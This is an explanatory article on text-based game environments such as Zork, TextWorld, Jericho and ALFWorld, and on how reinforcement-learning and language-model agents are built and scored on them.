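# Text-based game environments as tests of language-model agents: TextWorld, ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and their relatives

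## What is a text game, and what must an agent do to play one?

A text game simulates a world, describes it in text, and lets a player act on it by typing short commands. People also call these games text adventures or, when a human author wrote them, interactive fiction. The best known is Zork, which began at MIT in 1977 and which the company Infocom sold from 1980 as Zork I. Artificial-intelligence researchers used such games to train programs that learn by trial and error, and they now use them to test agents built on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An agent here is a program that takes in the game's text and produces the next command.

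### The play loop

Zork I opens with the player standing "in an open field west of a white house", beside a small mailbox. The game doesn't list the available commands. If the player types "open mailbox", the game reports a leaflet inside; if the player then types "take leaflet", it replies "Taken." *TextWorld* (Côté, Kádár et al., 2018) introduces the genre with this exchange. The player and the game interact only in this way. The game prints some text (an observation), the player types a command, and the game updates its world and prints the next observation. An episode is one play, from the opening to the end of the game or to a cut-off that the experimenter sets.

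In the University of Illinois' *zork transcript*, a short record of play, the player walks south and then east around the house, opens a window that is ajar, and climbs into a kitchen, where a sack and a bottle of water are on the table. The living room to the west has a trophy case, a sword, a brass lantern and a large rug. The player takes the lantern and moves the rug, which uncovers a trap door.

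Players call every location a room, even an open field. The rooms connect into a map that need not behave like real space, so going north and then south may not lead back to the starting point. In Zork, the trap door in the living room slams shut behind anyone who goes down, and someone bars it from above, so the player has to find another way out. Rooms contain objects, and an object's attributes determine what the player can do with it. For example, a lamp is portable, and a sandwich is portable and edible. The objects a player carries are the inventory. Zork limits how much the player can carry, so the player eventually has to choose what to leave behind.

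The part of the game that turns a typed line into an action is the parser, and it causes much of a beginner's trouble. Nearly every parser accepts "take" and "go", but only some accept "tickle" or "bribe", and the error messages differ from game to game. A command can also parse perfectly well and achieve nothing, like opening a mailbox that is already open. The commands that the game understands and that change its state at that moment are the admissible commands. Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Fiction Games*, estimate how rare they are. A modest vocabulary of 700 words yields $700^4$, or about 240 billion, four-word commands. Perhaps 100 million of those are grammatical and get past the parser, and perhaps a hundred would change anything in a given situation. (Some useful commands are not among the hundred. "Look" reprints the description of the room and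 "inventory" lists what the player holds; neither alters the world.)

Some text games have no parser. In a choice-based game the player picks from a list of commands, and in a hypertext game the player clicks on a link in the description. A list of options makes play easier because it shows what the player can do with the objects in the room. In Zork, which has a parser, the player has to guess that the rug can be moved.

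Most of these games keep score. Zork I offers 350 points, mainly for finding treasures and putting them in the trophy case, but also for reaching certain places. *How to Avoid Being Eaten by a Grue* (Prithviraj Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2020), which trained agents on the game, lists the early rewards: 5 points for an egg, 10 for reaching the kitchen, and 25 for reaching the cellar under the trap door. Taking the lantern earns nothing, but players need it because the cellar is dark and a monster called a grue kills players who wander in the dark.

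A player can also make a game unwinnable without noticing. The game designer Andrew Plotkin, in *Unwinnability and Wishbringer* (2021), distinguishes this from losing. A player killed by a troll knows to go back and try again. But if the troll breaks the player's sword and the player runs away, play continues, possibly for hours, even though a later puzzle needs the sword. Researchers call this a dead state, meaning that the player can no longer reach the goal. Plotkin writes that it usually happens because an area closes with something vital still inside, the lamp runs out of fuel, the player destroys an object while experimenting or uses it up on the wrong puzzle, or the player has bad luck, as with the thief in Zork who wanders around stealing things. Players of the time took this for granted, saved often and expected to start over.

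Text games differ a good deal in how forgiving they are of mistakes. Plotkin proposed a scale for this, which IFDB's *Forgiveness Ratings* reproduce. A "merciful" game stays winnable whatever the player does. A "polite" one can become unwinnable, but the player can tell at once and undo the mistake. Zork is much harsher than either.

### The formal definition

Reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, has a standard description for problems of this shape: the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the present action, not on how the world got there. "Partially observable" means that the agent never sees the full state. Côté and colleagues define a text game as a POMDP $(S, T, A, \Omega, O, R, \gamma)$.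 In Zork the symbols stand for the following:

- $S$ is the set of states. The state $s_t$ at turn $t$ is everything the program keeps track of: the player's location, the contents of the mailbox, the position of the rug, the life left in the lantern, the whereabouts of the thief.
- $A$ is the set of actions. It is simplest to think of whole commands $c_t$, such as "open mailbox". (Côté and colleagues have their agents compose commands one word at a time, so strictly their $A$ is a set of words.)
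- $T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, c_t)$ is the transition function, the probability that a command leads from one state to another. "Open mailbox" leads with certainty to a state in which the mailbox is open. A blow at the troll can turn out in several ways. Most text games are deterministic and Zork I is an exception. Its rules are no secret: in *Preserving code that shaped generations* (2025), Microsoft announced that it was releasing the source code under an open licence.
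- $\Omega$ is the set of possible observations, and $O(o_t \mid s_t, c_{t-1})$ gives the probability of each one, given the state and the last command. After "open mailbox" the player gets a line about a leaflet and no hint of a trap door on the other side of the wall.
- $R(s_t, c_t)$ is the reward, which in practice is the change in the score: 0 for taking the leaflet, 10 for climbing into the kitchen.
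- $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes late rewards count for less than early ones.

The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can on average, after discounting. If $r_t$ is the reward on turn $t$, it has to make $E\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\right]$ as large as possible. In Zork, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and the first command counted as turn 0, the player can reach the kitchen on turn 3, which is worth $0.9^3 \times 10 \approx 7.3$. A player who then takes the lantern, moves the rug, opens the trap door, lights the lantern and goes down reaches the cellar on turn 9, for another $0.9^9 \times 25 \approx 9.7$. Skipping the lantern saves two turns and raises the second figure to about 12.0. Going down in the dark therefore gives a higher return up to this point, but the grue then blocks every later reward. An agent that learns from points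 alone has to discover that skipping the lantern led to that loss.

### Why the latest observation is not enough

Côté and colleagues illustrate partial observability with an agent that walks into a room and reads that it contains a locked blue chest. If the agent picked up a blue key earlier, it should unlock the chest. If it saw a blue key in another room and left it there, it should go back for it. If it has never seen one, it should keep exploring. The observation can be word for word the same in all three cases, so an agent that decides from the latest observation alone will make the same choice each time and be wrong in at least two cases.

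The "inventory" command would settle the first case, since it lists what the agent holds, but it would not reveal a key on a table three rooms away. Nor are past replies much help taken singly: the game may answer "Taken" both to "take blue key" and to "take red apple", so the reply means something only next to the command that produced it. What the agent needs is a rule that takes in the whole history,

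$$c_t = \pi(o_0, c_0, o_1, c_1, \ldots, c_{t-1}, o_t),$$

or else some summary of the history that preserves whatever will matter later. In RL the rule $\pi$ is called a policy. Deciding what will matter is the hard part. Hausknecht and colleagues describe the same puzzle from the other end: a person who finds the chest first makes a mental note to return if a key turns up, and perhaps marks the place on a map. The agent has to store a fact before it has any use for it, and then know the way back.

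### The environments

In this field, an environment is a game or set of games together with the code that lets a program play them. TextWorld generates new games with as many rooms and objects as the researcher asks for. Jericho connects agents to existing games written for human players, such as Zork I. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) turns household chores into text games that match scenes in a 3D simulator. *ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) sets 30 tasks from the elementary-school science curriculum in a simulated building and its surroundings. Two newer collections target LLMs in particular. *TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) combines games from all four of these environments into one test, and *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) uses 25 of Infocom's classic games.

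### How a language model plays

A language model on its own only continues text. To make it an agent, a researcher writes a short script that sits between the model and the game and runs a loop:

1. The script gives the model a system prompt, a standing instruction that stays in place for the whole episode.
2. It starts the game and passes the opening observation to the model, in the place where a user's message would normally go.
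3. The model writes a reply, which may contain some reasoning and must contain one command.
4. The script extracts the command and types it into the game.
5. It adds the reply and the game's new observation to the conversation, sends the whole of it back to the model, and returns to step 3.

The system prompt can be very short. Cui and colleagues do little more than tell the model that it is playing a text-based game and should finish with the highest score, ask for "a \*single\* short phrase" each turn, and suggest the "help" command when it is stuck. In *Playing With AI*, Gerrits (2026) tested a basic and an advanced prompt on Zork I. The basic prompt gives little beyond the game's name and the answer format, while the advanced one condenses the original manual, including its movement commands, combat advice and a warning about grues.

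The model's weights do not change during play, so it can learn about a particular game only from the text in its input, and the history in that input grows with every turn. In the runs of Phan and colleagues, the input could exceed 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), all of which had to fit in the model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. Resending the history each turn would take a huge amount of computation if the computer had to process it all again, but most of it can be read from a cache of text already processed. Claude Opus 4 took in 524 million input tokens over the 25 games, and 522 million of them came from the cache.

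So the words about the blue key from turn 12 are still in the input on turn 300, but the model may not use them. In Gerrits's runs, ChatGPT had the full conversation of the current game and still went back several times to open the mailbox it had already emptied.

Reasoning is optional, and researchers differ in how much of it they keep in the model's history. Phan and colleagues ask for a brief justification with each command and keep both, but discard any longer thinking that preceded them. Cui and colleagues discard the reasoning after every turn when they test models that reason at length. The model can then see its past moves but not its plans, and Cui and colleagues found that its reasoning on one turn sometimes contradicted its reasoning on the next.

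### Harnesses and step limits

The software around the model is its harness. Even the bare loop is a simple harness, and developers can add a great deal to it. Phan and colleagues point out that agents that play Pokémon often rely on automatic summaries of the history, pathfinding tools and external notepads. They allow none of those in their own test, but they save the game after every command so that the model can return to any earlier turn, and in one version they also supply Infocom's official hint booklets. Jericho offers its own aids, which Hausknecht and colleagues call handicaps: a fixed random seed, saving and loading, the game's vocabulary and command templates, a list of valid actions, and the internal tree that records where every object is.

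Each of these aids removes part of the problem that the formal definition describes. A list of valid actions turns a parser game into a choice-based one. The object tree exposes much of the hidden state, and would show the agent in the blue-chest room exactly where the key is. An agent that can restore a saved game loses only the turns since the mistake that led to a dead state, provided it realises that it made one. For example, an agent might drop its lantern to mark its path through a maze, as Claude did in one of Gerrits's runs, and later walk into a dark area without a light. It could get the lantern back with one command by restoring an earlier turn, but without saved games it would have to retrace its way through the maze, if it still could. Two scores on the same game are therefore hard to compare unless the harnesses match.

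Experimenters also have to decide how many commands to allow. Gerrits and Phan and colleagues allow 500, while Cui and colleagues allow 100, mainly to save money. The limit stops an agent that is going around in circles, but it also caps the score of one that is playing well. Cui and colleagues calculated that in the Jericho games, an agent following each game's walkthrough, a list of commands that completes the game, would collect only about 57% of the available points within 100 commands.

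## Why were these environments built for reinforcement learning?

By 2015, RL had produced agents that played Atari video games about as well as people do, using the pixels on the screen to choose among a few joystick moves. Text games offered researchers a different problem, because an agent has to read to find out where it is and write to do anything. It also has to make long sequences of decisions. Côté and colleagues estimate that in most text games even a player on the best route gets a reward only once every 10 to 20 commands. An action with no visible effect, such as flipping a switch, may still be essential for finishing the game.

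Text also leaves out physical detail. In a text game, "open door" opens the door, and the agent doesn't have to find the knob, grip it and turn it. Researchers can therefore study planning without also solving vision and motor control.

### Learning to read from reward

In *Language Understanding for Text-based Games using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Narasimhan, Kulkarni and Barzilay at MIT built an agent that received only the text on the screen and the rewards. Earlier researchers had usually given their programs the game's true state or hand-annotated transcripts.

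The agent used Q-learning. It kept an estimate, $Q(s,a)$, of how much discounted reward it would collect if it gave command $a$ in situation $s$ and played as well as it could afterwards. After each command it received a reward $r$ and saw a new situation $s'$, and it moved the old estimate towards a better-informed one:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

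Here $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the correction. Suppose opening a window earns nothing but lets the agent climb into a kitchen for 10 points. The value of reaching the kitchen then spreads back to the command that opened the window and, with more play, to earlier commands. In principle, this lets Q-learning handle long chains of decisions.

A table of estimates would need a row for every possible description, so Narasimhan and colleagues used a neural network. One part, a long short-term memory network (LSTM), processed the description word by word and turned it into a list of numbers. Another part used those numbers to score every verb and object. The score of "eat apple" was the average of the scores for "eat" and "apple".

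They wrote one of their two test games, Home World, themselves. It is set in a house with four rooms and has four quests, whose descriptions can mention a need the player does not have. For example, "Not you are sleepy now but you are hungry now" means that the player should go to the kitchen and eat the apple, not take a nap. A version of the agent that counted words but ignored their order completed about 46% of the quests, since it could not tell this sentence from the one with "sleepy" and "hungry" swapped. The LSTM version completed 100%.

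Fantasy World came with an existing game engine and is much wordier, with a vocabulary of 1,340 words and up to 100 descriptions of a single room. The LSTM agent completed its quest there, crossing a broken bridge, 96% of the time. But the crossing takes as few as five commands, and an agent that looked only at pairs of neighbouring words succeeded 97% of the time, though less efficiently. Narasimhan and colleagues left out a harder Fantasy World quest, finding a secret tomb, because it requires the player to remember events and plan ahead. Their agent had no memory and chose every command from the current description.

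### How TextWorld builds a game

A game like Zork presents all of its difficulties at once. If an agent scores zero, the researcher can't easily tell whether it misread the text, wrote commands that the parser rejected, forgot something, or never found a reward. There is also only one Zork, so an agent that trains on it long enough may memorise a route. Côté and colleagues built TextWorld to address both problems. It generates as many games as the researcher wants under the same rules, at a difficulty the researcher sets.

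Their own example is a kitchen with a table, a fridge and an apple. TextWorld stores the state of such a game as a list of facts: `at(player, kitchen)`, `at(table, kitchen)`, `at(fridge, kitchen)`, `closed(fridge)` and `in(apple, fridge)`. A set of rules determines how commands change the list. Three of them are enough for this game:

| Command | Needs and keeps | Uses up | Creates |
|---|---|---|---|
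| open fridge | player and fridge in the same room | `closed(fridge)` | `open(fridge)` |
| take apple from fridge | player and fridge in the same room, `open(fridge)` | `in(apple, fridge)` | `in(apple, inventory)` |
| eat apple | nothing else | `in(apple, inventory)` | `eaten(apple)` |

Côté and colleagues write the rules in linear logic, in which applying a rule can use up facts. In ordinary logic a fact stays true once established, so the apple would still be in the fridge after the player ate it. A command is admissible when all the facts it requires are on the list. At the start of this game, the only admissible command is "open fridge".

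The generator starts a new game by drawing a map with a random walk over a grid. The designer chooses the number of rooms, the size of the grid and whether the rooms have doors between them. A small grid gives a compact map with more loops. The generator then scatters objects evenly across the rooms, some of them on or inside other objects.

The generator then creates the quest, a chain of commands in which each one creates a fact that the next one needs. It can work backwards from the goal. Here the goal is `eaten(apple)`, and the player stands in an otherwise empty kitchen. The player must be holding an apple to eat it, so the generator puts one in the player's inventory. The player could have taken the apple from an open container, so the generator creates an open fridge and moves the apple inside. The player could have opened the fridge, so the generator closes it. This is the starting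 state of the game, and the solution is "open fridge", "take apple from fridge", "eat apple". Because the generator built the game by undoing a solution, the player is certain to have a way to win.

A grammar then turns the facts into English. It consists of sentence patterns with slots, such as "There is a [noun] here. It is [adjective].", and lists of words to fill them. The adjectives "dusty" and "red" and the nouns "box" and "cup" give four possible objects. Adjectives sometimes carry information. For example, a red key always opens the red chest or door. Finally, TextWorld translates the world and its descriptions into Inform 7, a language for writing interactive fiction, and compiles them into a game that a person could play.

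The games in the 2018 version are simpler than human-written ones in some ways that no setting could change. Each command in a quest depends only on the previous one, so there are no side quests that come together later. There are no other characters, and nothing happens unless the player acts, so the games can't include anything like Zork's thief.

### What the designer can switch off

The generator keeps the complete state of the game, so TextWorld can hand parts of it to the agent:

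| Difficulty | In a game like Zork | What TextWorld can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | The player has to visit rooms and open containers | List every object, or reveal the full state, for example that a blue chest is locked and holds a red apple |
| Free-form commands | The player may type anything | Limit the vocabulary, or offer the admissible commands as a list of choices |
| Sparse reward | Points come rarely | Reward each command that brings the goal nearer |
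| Varied language | Rich descriptions | Use a bare grammar with names like "snack3" and "stand0" |
| Unclear goal | The player has to work out what to do | Give instructions for every step, or only for the last one |

To compute intermediate rewards, TextWorld keeps a list of commands that would win the game from the current state and checks after each turn whether the list has become shorter or longer. At the start of the apple game the list has three commands. "Open fridge" leaves two, so the agent gets a positive reward. If it then closes the fridge, the list returns to three and the reward is negative. Taking the apple and then putting it on the table also earns a negative reward for the second command, because the agent has to pick the apple up again. A command that doesn't affect the quest earns 0. Without the intermediate reward option, the agent would receive nothing until it ate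 the apple.

A program can calculate how many commands remain in a solution only if it knows where everything is and what every command would do. TextWorld can also run existing games such as Zork, but it gets much less information about their state and can't make this calculation for them. Intermediate rewards based on this calculation lead the agent along a solution that it would otherwise have had to find, so a good score with these rewards is little evidence of how well the agent explores.

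For their baseline tests Côté and colleagues used a set of generated games called Treasure Hunter. The agent starts in a random maze with two objects and must pick up the one that the opening message names. The right object earns +1, the wrong one earns −1, and running out of 1,000 commands earns 0. They tested two existing agents, BYU and Golovin, which write their own commands, and a random agent that picked from the list of admissible commands. Each played 100 new games at each level and saw each game only once. The average scores at five of the levels were:

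| Level | Rooms | Random | BYU | Golovin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 5 | −0.16 | −0.33 | −0.35 |
| 10 | 5 | −0.14 | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 30 | 20 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The two purpose-built agents did well only when the maze was nearly empty and the quest was one command long. At higher levels they usually used up their allowed commands and scored near zero, while the random agent did better. Côté and colleagues point out that the comparison isn't fair, but it shows how much the list of admissible commands helps. On 50 human-written games, the two agents and a simpler one that chose from a short fixed set of commands got low scores on a few games and zero on many.

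### Jericho and the number of possible commands

Gelhausen, Fischer and Peters (2022) note in *Affordance Extraction with an External Knowledge Database for Text-Based Simulated Environments* that people often find the solutions to TextWorld games very easy or even obvious. Jericho instead uses games that people wrote to entertain other people. Hausknecht and colleagues sort its games into three groups. Detective, which even simple agents can finish, is "possible". Zork I, with a 400-command walkthrough and a reward about every nine commands, is "difficult". Anchorhead, a horror game in which the player has to stack trash cans to reach a second-floor window, is "extreme".

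Since nobody can regenerate Zork with an easier parser, Jericho has to reduce the number of commands in some other way. It extracts from each game the patterns that its parser uses, such as "put _ in _", and these are called templates. The agent chooses a template and fills the blanks with words from the game's vocabulary. Zork I has 237 templates, with at most two blanks each, and its parser knows 697 words. That vocabulary gives $697^4$, or about 236 billion, four-word commands. With templates there are at most

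$$237 \times 697^2 \approx 115{,}000{,}000.$$

That is about 2,050 times fewer. A player needs five-word commands to finish Zork I, and there are about $1.6 \times 10^{14}$ of those, over a million times the number of filled templates.

Still, 115 million commands are far too many to try one by one, so Jericho can also search for the admissible ones. It saves the game, fills every template with the objects it finds in the current situation, runs each resulting command, checks whether the game's internal object tree has changed, and restores the saved game. It occasionally misses a command whose effect doesn't show up in the tree. With ten objects in reach, this could take up to $237 \times 10 \times 10 = 23{,}700$ trial commands for a single turn. In Zork I, the resulting list contains at most about fifty commands, according to Tuyls, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Stage Episodic Control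 for Strategic Exploration in Text Games*.

### How the agents chose a command

Given the list of commands, an agent only has to rank them. The standard method was the deep reinforcement relevance network (DRRN), which He, Chen and colleagues (2015) had designed for choice-based games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with a Natural Language Action Space*. One network turns the text of the situation into a vector, and another does the same for the text of a command. The product of the two vectors is the Q-value of giving that command in that situation. The agent can therefore score commands it has never seen, and the number of options can change from turn to turn. On the choice-based game *Saving John*, DRRN reached an average final reward of 18.7, compared with 9.0 for the best of the ordinary deep Q-networks in the same test.

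Hausknecht and colleagues trained a version of DRRN on Zork I, and their record of a trained agent's play shows the Q-values at work. On the first turn the agent rated "open mailbox" at 15.8 and the three available directions between 12.7 and 13.6. It opened the mailbox, took the leaflet, walked around the house and opened the window, and the value of its chosen command rose each time, from 15.8 to 17.5, 19.6, 22.1 and 25.6. The last command, which took it into the kitchen for 10 points, stood at 28.7. The steady rise is the effect of the discount factor, as the 10 points came nearer. (The leaflet earns no points, so the agent's preference for the mailbox was a mistake in its estimates.)

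Hausknecht and colleagues' Template-DQN has to compose its own commands. It scores the templates, the words for the first blank and the words for the second blank separately, then combines the highest scorers. "Take" and "north" can therefore each score highest and form the useless command "take north". During training, the list of admissible commands steers it towards sensible templates and words.

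In *Graph Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Natural Language Action Spaces*, Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht (2020) tried to give such an agent a memory. Their agent, KG-A2C, keeps a knowledge graph, a set of three-part statements such as (kitchen, down, cellar), and updates it after every command. The graph helps the agent represent its current situation and also limits its commands, since the agent normally fills a template's blanks only with objects in the graph. It chooses the template first, then each word based on its earlier choices, which makes commands such as "take north" less likely.

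KG-A2C learns by advantage actor-critic. One part of its network, the actor, chooses commands, and another, the critic, predicts how much reward will follow from a situation. If a command turns out better than the critic predicted, the actor becomes more likely to choose it again.

KG-A2C matched or beat Template-DQN on 23 of 28 games and scored 34 points on Zork I. But when Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht removed the agent's parts one at a time, the graph mattered less than the templates and admissible commands that Jericho supplied. On Zork I, a version without the graph also reached about 34 points, though somewhat more slowly. Across the 28 games, the filter helped on ten and hurt on six. Without the training signal from the list of admissible commands, the agent scored nothing, and a version that wrote commands word by word, without templates, reached 8 points.

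Nearly every agent of the period stopped at about 35 points in Zork I, because that is roughly what a player can collect without getting past the troll under the house. The fight with the troll involves timing as well as saving the sword for it, and *Algorithmic Improvements for Deep Reinforcement Learning applied to Interactive Fiction* (2019) suggests that getting through it takes a more intelligent way of exploring.

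People also have trouble with the troll in Zork I. Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht asked ten people who knew interactive fiction, but not this game, to play it without a walkthrough. Half of them reached about 40 points before the troll killed them, mostly because they had not brought a weapon. Three died earlier with 5 to 15 points, and two got well past the troll and scored around 70. After training for 1.6 million commands, DRRN scored a little lower than a typical newcomer did on the first try.

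Tuyls and colleagues got further in 2022 with an agent called XTX. It begins each episode by imitating its own best earlier runs, which brings it back to the edge of the territory it knows, and then switches to a policy that rewards it for trying new things. The scores on Zork I, out of 350, were:

| Agent | How it arrives at a command | Score | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Picks from 11 common commands | 0 | 0% |
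| Template-DQN | Scores templates and words separately | 9.9 | 2.8% |
| NAIL | Follows hand-written rules, without training | 10.3 | 2.9% |
| DRRN | Ranks the admissible commands | 32.6 | 9.3% |
| KG-A2C | Fills templates, with a knowledge graph as filter | 34 | 9.7% |
| XTX | Imitates its best runs, then explores the admissible commands | 103 (67 with the game's randomness on) | 29% (19%) |

Except for NAIL and the random agent, these agents had practised on Zork I itself before the test, so their results show how well a method could learn one game but give almost no evidence of whether the agent could play another. NAIL got a single attempt, without the aids known as handicaps.

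### The cooking competition

Microsoft Research tried to test that second ability in a competition in the first half of 2019. The organisers stressed in the launch announcement, *First TextWorld Problems* (2018), that the recipe, the location of the ingredients and the layout of the house would change from game to game, so that an agent could not memorise a procedure. *LeDeepChef* (2019), which describes the agent that came second, places the competition between mastering one game and playing any game.

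In each game, the hungry agent has to find the cookbook, gather the ingredients, prepare them and eat the meal. The example in *TextWorldExpress* (Jansen and Côté, 2022) takes 12 commands. The recipe in the kitchen cookbook requires a purple potato, diced and fried, and a yellow bell pepper, roasted. The agent gets a knife from the cutlery drawer, goes south to the backyard, picks up both vegetables, returns, dices the potato, cooks it on the stove, cooks the pepper in the oven, prepares the meal and eats it. The kitchen also contains an apple and a hot pepper, which the agent doesn't need. The agent fails if it slices an ingredient that it should have diced.

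The organisers provided 4,440 training games of 222 types, each with a label that lists its difficulties. *Learn How to Cook a New Recipe in a New House* (2019) explains the label "recipe3 + take3 + open + drop + go9". The recipe has three ingredients, the player must find all three and open doors, the player may have to drop something to make room, and the house has nine rooms. The final test used 514 hidden games. Each agent played every game ten times, with 100 commands per attempt, and earned points for picking up and preparing the right ingredients and for completing and eating the meal. It could request extra information from TextWorld, but this reduced its score.

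Pedro Lima, a data scientist, won with 91.9% of the available points, or 70.8% after the deduction. The second-placed agent had 85.6% and 65.9%. Lima's notes on the solution, *First TextWorld Challenge*, show that the winning agent had learned very little from reward. TextWorld supplies the winning sequence of commands for each training game, and Lima used these to train BERT, an early language model, to tell right commands from wrong ones. Another BERT model found object names in the text, and the agent put these into 31 command templates to list its options. To avoid getting stuck in loops, it counted how often it had tried each command in each state and favoured the ones it had tried less.

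Microsoft Research's *First TextWorld Problems, the competition*, which announced the results, concluded that a pre-trained language model could help an agent cope with games it had never seen. It also noted that the games seemed to need little long-term planning, since an agent with limited means of planning won most of the points. The organisers considered this a fault of the games. Cui and colleagues still include ten of these cooking games in TALES, where they are among the easier tasks.

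### Faster games, and a return to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs an enormous amount of practice, and the simulators were slow. Jansen and Côté measured about 300 commands per second for TextWorld, 20 for ScienceWorld and one for Jericho. Most text-game tools run their games on the Z-machine, a virtual machine then almost 40 years old and designed for portability rather than speed. Jericho also does thousands of trial runs each turn to find the admissible commands.

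TextWorldExpress avoids both problems. Jansen and Côté rewrote three popular types of TextWorld game, including the cooking game, in a fast programming language, and their code works out the admissible commands as the game runs. It runs about 212,000 commands per second on a single processor thread, or 32,000 when controlled from Python. A billion commands would take about 38 days in the original TextWorld and about an hour in TextWorldExpress on an eight-core computer. For small games, it can also compute every possible sequence of commands in advance and look up the results, at about 4 million commands per second. But the file for each game grows so quickly that a gigabyte covers sequences of only 8 to 12 commands.

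To gain speed, TextWorldExpress gives up flexible parsing and accepts a command only in the exact form in which it appears on the list, with no synonyms or misspellings. New games also take about a day of programming, whereas TextWorld has its own language for describing them. A faster game makes little difference when the agent is a large language model, because the model is then the slow part, as Jansen and Côté noted in 2022.

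Researchers have nonetheless gone back to training on these games, now with language models as the agents. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained small versions of the open model Qwen-2.5 on generated TextWorld games and tested them on 100 new ones. *DPEPO* (2026) used ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. *AgentWorld* (2026) used ALFWorld's 3,553 training games, and four different RL algorithms all substantially improved a four-billion-parameter model, including on games from a separate "unseen" set. Unlike the agent of 2015, these models can already read when their training on the games begins, but they still struggle with sparse reward. ALFWorld gives a reward only for a finished task, and the model in *A Practitioner's Guide* never finished one at first, so it had no successes to learn from. The researchers had to train it on 300 demonstrations before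 RL could start.

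## How do ALFWorld and ScienceWorld turn a household or a science lesson into text?

Shridhar and colleagues built ALFWorld to find out whether an agent could learn household chores by reading and typing, then carry them out in a 3D simulator. They started from ALFRED, a benchmark in which a simulated robot sees a room through a camera and has to fulfil a request such as "put a pan on the dining table". The robot moves forward, turns, and looks up or down in small steps, and it can pick up, put down, open, close or switch on objects in view. ALFRED also supplies step-by-step directions, such as walking over to the microwave, but ALFWorld gives the agent only the goal.

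### From a 3D room to a text game

ALFWorld describes each ALFRED scene in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation for situations and the actions that change them. The TextWorld engine then turns the description into a game. As in TextWorld's apple game, the engine stores the state as a list of facts, such as `in(mug, microwave)`, and uses sentence templates to produce the English text.

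TextWorld generates its rooms, but ALFWorld's games match 120 rooms in a 3D simulator: 30 kitchens, 30 bedrooms, 30 bathrooms and 30 living rooms. An agent can therefore practise a chore in text and then attempt the same chore in 3D. The text commands are much coarser than the 3D actions. "Go to countertop 1" replaces a series of steps and turns, and "heat potato 1 with microwave 1" covers both putting the potato in and switching the microwave on. Shridhar and colleagues left out ALFRED's tasks that involve slicing things or carrying them in a bowl.

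The remaining tasks fall into six types:

| Task type | Example | Training games | Seen rooms | Unseen rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | Put a plate on the coffee table | 790 | 35 | 24 |
| Examine in light | Examine a book under the lamp | 308 | 13 | 18 |
| Clean and place | Clean the knife and put it in the drawer | 650 | 27 | 31 |
| Heat and place | Heat a mug and put it on the coffee table | 459 | 16 | 23 |
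| Cool and place | Put a cool bottle on the countertop | 533 | 25 | 21 |
| Pick two and place | Put two pencils in the drawer | 813 | 24 | 17 |
| All | | 3,553 | 140 | 134 |

The last two columns are test sets. The "seen" games use rooms from training but change the objects, for example by putting two blue pencils on a shelf instead of three red ones in a drawer. The "unseen" games use rooms that are new to the agent.

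### One task, command by command

ALFWorld's commands are go to, take, put, open, close, use (for lamps), heat, cool, clean, examine and inventory, plus a few others such as look and help. In one game that Shridhar and colleagues print, the agent is in a bathroom and has to put a clean cloth in the bathtub basin. The opening text lists 17 places where objects might be, including six drawers, but not their contents.

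1. "Go to drawer 5". The drawer is closed.
2. "Open drawer 5". It contains a candle.
3. "Close drawer 5".
4. "Go to countertop 1". On it are two cloths, a soap bottle and a candle.
5. "Take cloth 1 from countertop 1".
6. "Go to sinkbasin 1". It is empty.
7. "Clean cloth 1 with sinkbasin 1".
8. "Go to bathtubbasin 1". It holds a bar of soap.
9. "Put cloth 1 in/on bathtubbasin 1". The game replies "You won!" and gives a reward of 1.

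The agent gets no reward for the first eight of its nine commands. It would have needed only six if it had gone to the countertop first, and most of the difficulty in ALFWorld lies in this kind of search. The agent can reach any place on the list with one command, so it doesn't have to find a route. But a living room in another of the printed games has 31 places, 21 of them drawers. Going to every drawer and opening it would take 42 commands, and Shridhar and colleagues ended their training episodes after 50.

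ALFWorld also lets the agent hold only one object at a time, a rule the opening text doesn't mention. In the living-room game, the agent has to put two remote controls in an armchair, so it must make two trips. If it tries to pick up the second remote while holding the first, the game prints "Nothing happens". It prints the same message for every other failure, such as a misspelled command or an attempt to take something from a place the agent hasn't gone to. Cui and colleagues point out that the picture from the simulator originally made up for such uninformative text. An agent that plays only the text version has to work out why a command didn't work, and even strong models often failed to discover the one-object rule.

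### BUTLER, and what transferred to the simulator

People can plan a chore without seeing the kitchen because they know that apples are usually in kitchens, that things are washed in a sink rather than a fridge, and that an apple should be washed before it is cut. Shridhar and colleagues conjectured that an agent would learn this sort of thing more easily in text, where it doesn't have to deal with camera images and collisions, and that the knowledge would still help it in unfamiliar 3D rooms.

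ALFWorld's agent, BUTLER, has three parts. The "brain", the only part that learns from the text games, reads the goal and the observations and writes the next command. In the simulator, the "vision" part detects objects in the camera image and lists them in a sentence such as "On table 1, you see a mug 1". The "body" converts the brain's command into robot movements, using a ready-made map of the room to plan its path.

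Shridhar and colleagues first tried to train the brain by reinforcement learning, with a reward for finishing the task. It made no real progress because it wrote its commands one token at a time, and they estimated the chance of randomly producing a valid ten-token command at about $7 \times 10^{-44}$. When they let it pick from a list of admissible commands, which the ALFWorld code can provide, it overfitted to the training games and completed no tasks in the simulator.

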